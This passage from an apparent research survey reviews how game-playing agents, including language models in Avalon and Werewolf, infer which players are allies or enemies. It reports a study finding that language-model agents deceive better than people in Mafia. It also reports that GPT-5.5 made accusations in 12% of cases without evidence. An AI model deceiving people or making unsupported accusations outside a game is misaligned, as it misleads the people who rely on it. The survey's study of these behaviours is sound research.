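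The danger target is the share of the game that has passed. The network therefore first learns to track elapsed time, and only the third stage can teach it how harmful a mistake would be. In a game of 40 steps, an agent that is 45% confident in another player would cooperate at step 10, when the target is 0.25, and compete at step 30, when it is 0.75.

The agent won 54.8% of games against its strongest rival, a method that learns from the average behaviour of the other players. It won 71.9% against DouZero, a strong program for a related game in which the teams are known. But DouZero is a weak comparison here, because the agent won about as often (72.1%) against a player that moved at random.

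Classifying the other players accounted for most of the agent's strength. The full agent won 71.9% of games against a version without either network. It won only 53% to 55% against versions that replaced the danger network with a constant, so varying the threshold helped much less. When the agent held both red tens and had no ally to find, it won only 40% of games against its strongest rival. Han and colleagues say that the relation network recognises teammates as well as top human players do, but they report no human results.

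Early in a game, the relation network was also biased toward classifying the next player as an enemy and the one who had just played as an ally. In Red-10, each player has to beat the previous cards or pass, so the next player's ordinary moves can look like attacks.

### Teammates that may have turned hostile

A team that normally cooperates can contain an enemy, for example if a robot malfunctions or an attacker takes control of it. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) give every teammate a hidden type, cooperative or hostile, drawn at random at the start of each episode. They assume that at most one teammate is hostile.

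Some earlier methods prepared for every teammate to be hostile at once, much as a foe-learner would. Others chose the strategy that did best on average over the initial probabilities of the types. Li and colleagues' learner updates those probabilities as it watches its teammates. If $H$ is what it has seen so far and $\theta$ says who is hostile, it chooses its strategy $\pi$ to achieve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_{\theta} \Pr(\theta \mid H)\, \min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(\pi, \hat\pi)$$

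where $\hat\pi$ is the hostile teammate's strategy and $V_\theta$ is the team's long-run reward. The learner can therefore cooperate with teammates it has come to trust while guarding against one it suspects.

Li and colleagues prove that, in the long run, this learner does at least as well against the worst possible traitor as one that relies on the initial probabilities. The proof assumes that the learner eventually identifies the traitor. A traitor can delay this by acting like an ally, but it does no damage in the meantime.

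The learner can't see its teammates' strategies, so Li and colleagues trained a network to estimate their types, using the true types as labels. In a battle from the video game StarCraft II, where one of the team's four units could turn traitor, their method earned about 25% more reward than earlier methods, averaged over several kinds of attack and malfunction. In one battle where the learner lacked that network, two damaged units retreated when the traitor advanced, as if an ally were coming to cover them. This left a third damaged unit exposed, and the enemy destroyed it.

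### Language models in social deduction games

Language-model agents can use conversation as evidence, but they still have to reason about the players jointly. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli et al., 2025) gives a simple example. Two of five players are evil. A mission by Alice and Bob fails, and so does one by Carol and Dave. Each mission must have included an evil player, so Eve, who went on neither, must be good. The smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 missed this. One wrong answer gave every player a 50% chance of being evil, which implies an average of 2.5 evil players when there are exactly two.

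Rahimirad and colleagues' agent, GRAIL, separates the two tasks. A probabilistic model tracks the roles from votes and mission results and enforces the rule that exactly two players are evil. A language model processes the chat and outputs whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same. With a small language model, GRAIL won 75% of its games against other programs even when it ignored the chat. An agent that relied only on the language model's judgements did much worse with smaller models.

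In Avalon games with one human teammate against two human Spies, GRAIL's votes separated clean missions from compromised ones more accurately than the human players' votes did. Its teams won 67% of games, compared with 27% for teams built on OpenAI's o4-mini. Each type of team played only 15 games, and the difference in win rates falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.054$).

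#### How accurately they identify roles

Most other studies use Werewolf, also known as Mafia, in which a hidden minority kills a player each night and all survivors vote someone out each day. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), Kao, Vats and Davis had GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts and name the two mafia members. It found at least one of them in 52% of games played by GPT-4o agents and 59% of games played by people, compared with about 38% and 40% for random guesses. It found both in 8% of the agents' games and 13% of the people's games.

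Kao and colleagues conclude that the language models deceive better than people. However, the agents' messages averaged 110 words and the people's 6, so the detector may simply have been less accurate on one kind of conversation. The comparison also covers only 35 games with agents and 28 with people, and in the few that reached a fourth day, the agents were easier to catch.

Telling allies from enemies is also hard for players in the middle of a game. In *CaM-Wolf* (2026), the best agent named other players' exact roles correctly 32.6% of the time after two rounds of discussion. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained a model to play the village side in nine-player Werewolf. Against nine opposing models, its role predictions had F1 scores between 0.52 and 0.64, where 1 means naming every enemy and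 accusing nobody else.

Listeners can also learn something about the accuser from an accusation. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) therefore measures how each accusation in Werewolf changes a listening model's belief about both the accuser and the accused.

#### How often they win

Zhang and colleagues' model won between 72% and 96% of the same games, even though its F1 scores were modest. It controlled every villager, so it could coordinate their votes, and a village can win without identifying everyone correctly. In *CaM-Wolf*, by contrast, the werewolves won much more often than the village, whichever language model was playing.

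*QUACK* (2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a game between a crew of Geese and hidden Ducks. Across nine settings, the Geese won 63% to 93% of games, and 52% to 93% of the players they ejected were Ducks. GPT-5.5 had the strongest crew, which won 81% of its games, but 12% of the model's accusations had no support in anything it had seen or heard.

The gap exists partly because wins are a noisy measure. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) makes this point about nine-player Werewolf and recommends studying the whole course of a game. An agent can lose despite a good inference if nobody believes it, or win despite a poor one if an opponent blunders.

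The noise also makes wins a poor training signal. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded a model only for winning Werewolf, its win rate peaked at about 88% and then fell back to 38%. Rewarding correct inferences worked better, raising a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy at identifying each Avalon player's team from 55% to 78%. Rewarding only wins did work for the Assassin in Avalon, whose success depends largely on one inference, the identity of Merlin. The trained Assassin said little during the game and focused on the final guess.

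Persuasion can even hurt a team that has identified the wrong suspects. In another Werewolf test, Zhang and colleagues changed only the models' instructions. When they told the villagers to plan how to influence the others, one small model's win rate fell from 21% to 12%. When they also told the villagers to keep track of who was probably a werewolf, the model's win rate rose to 34%.
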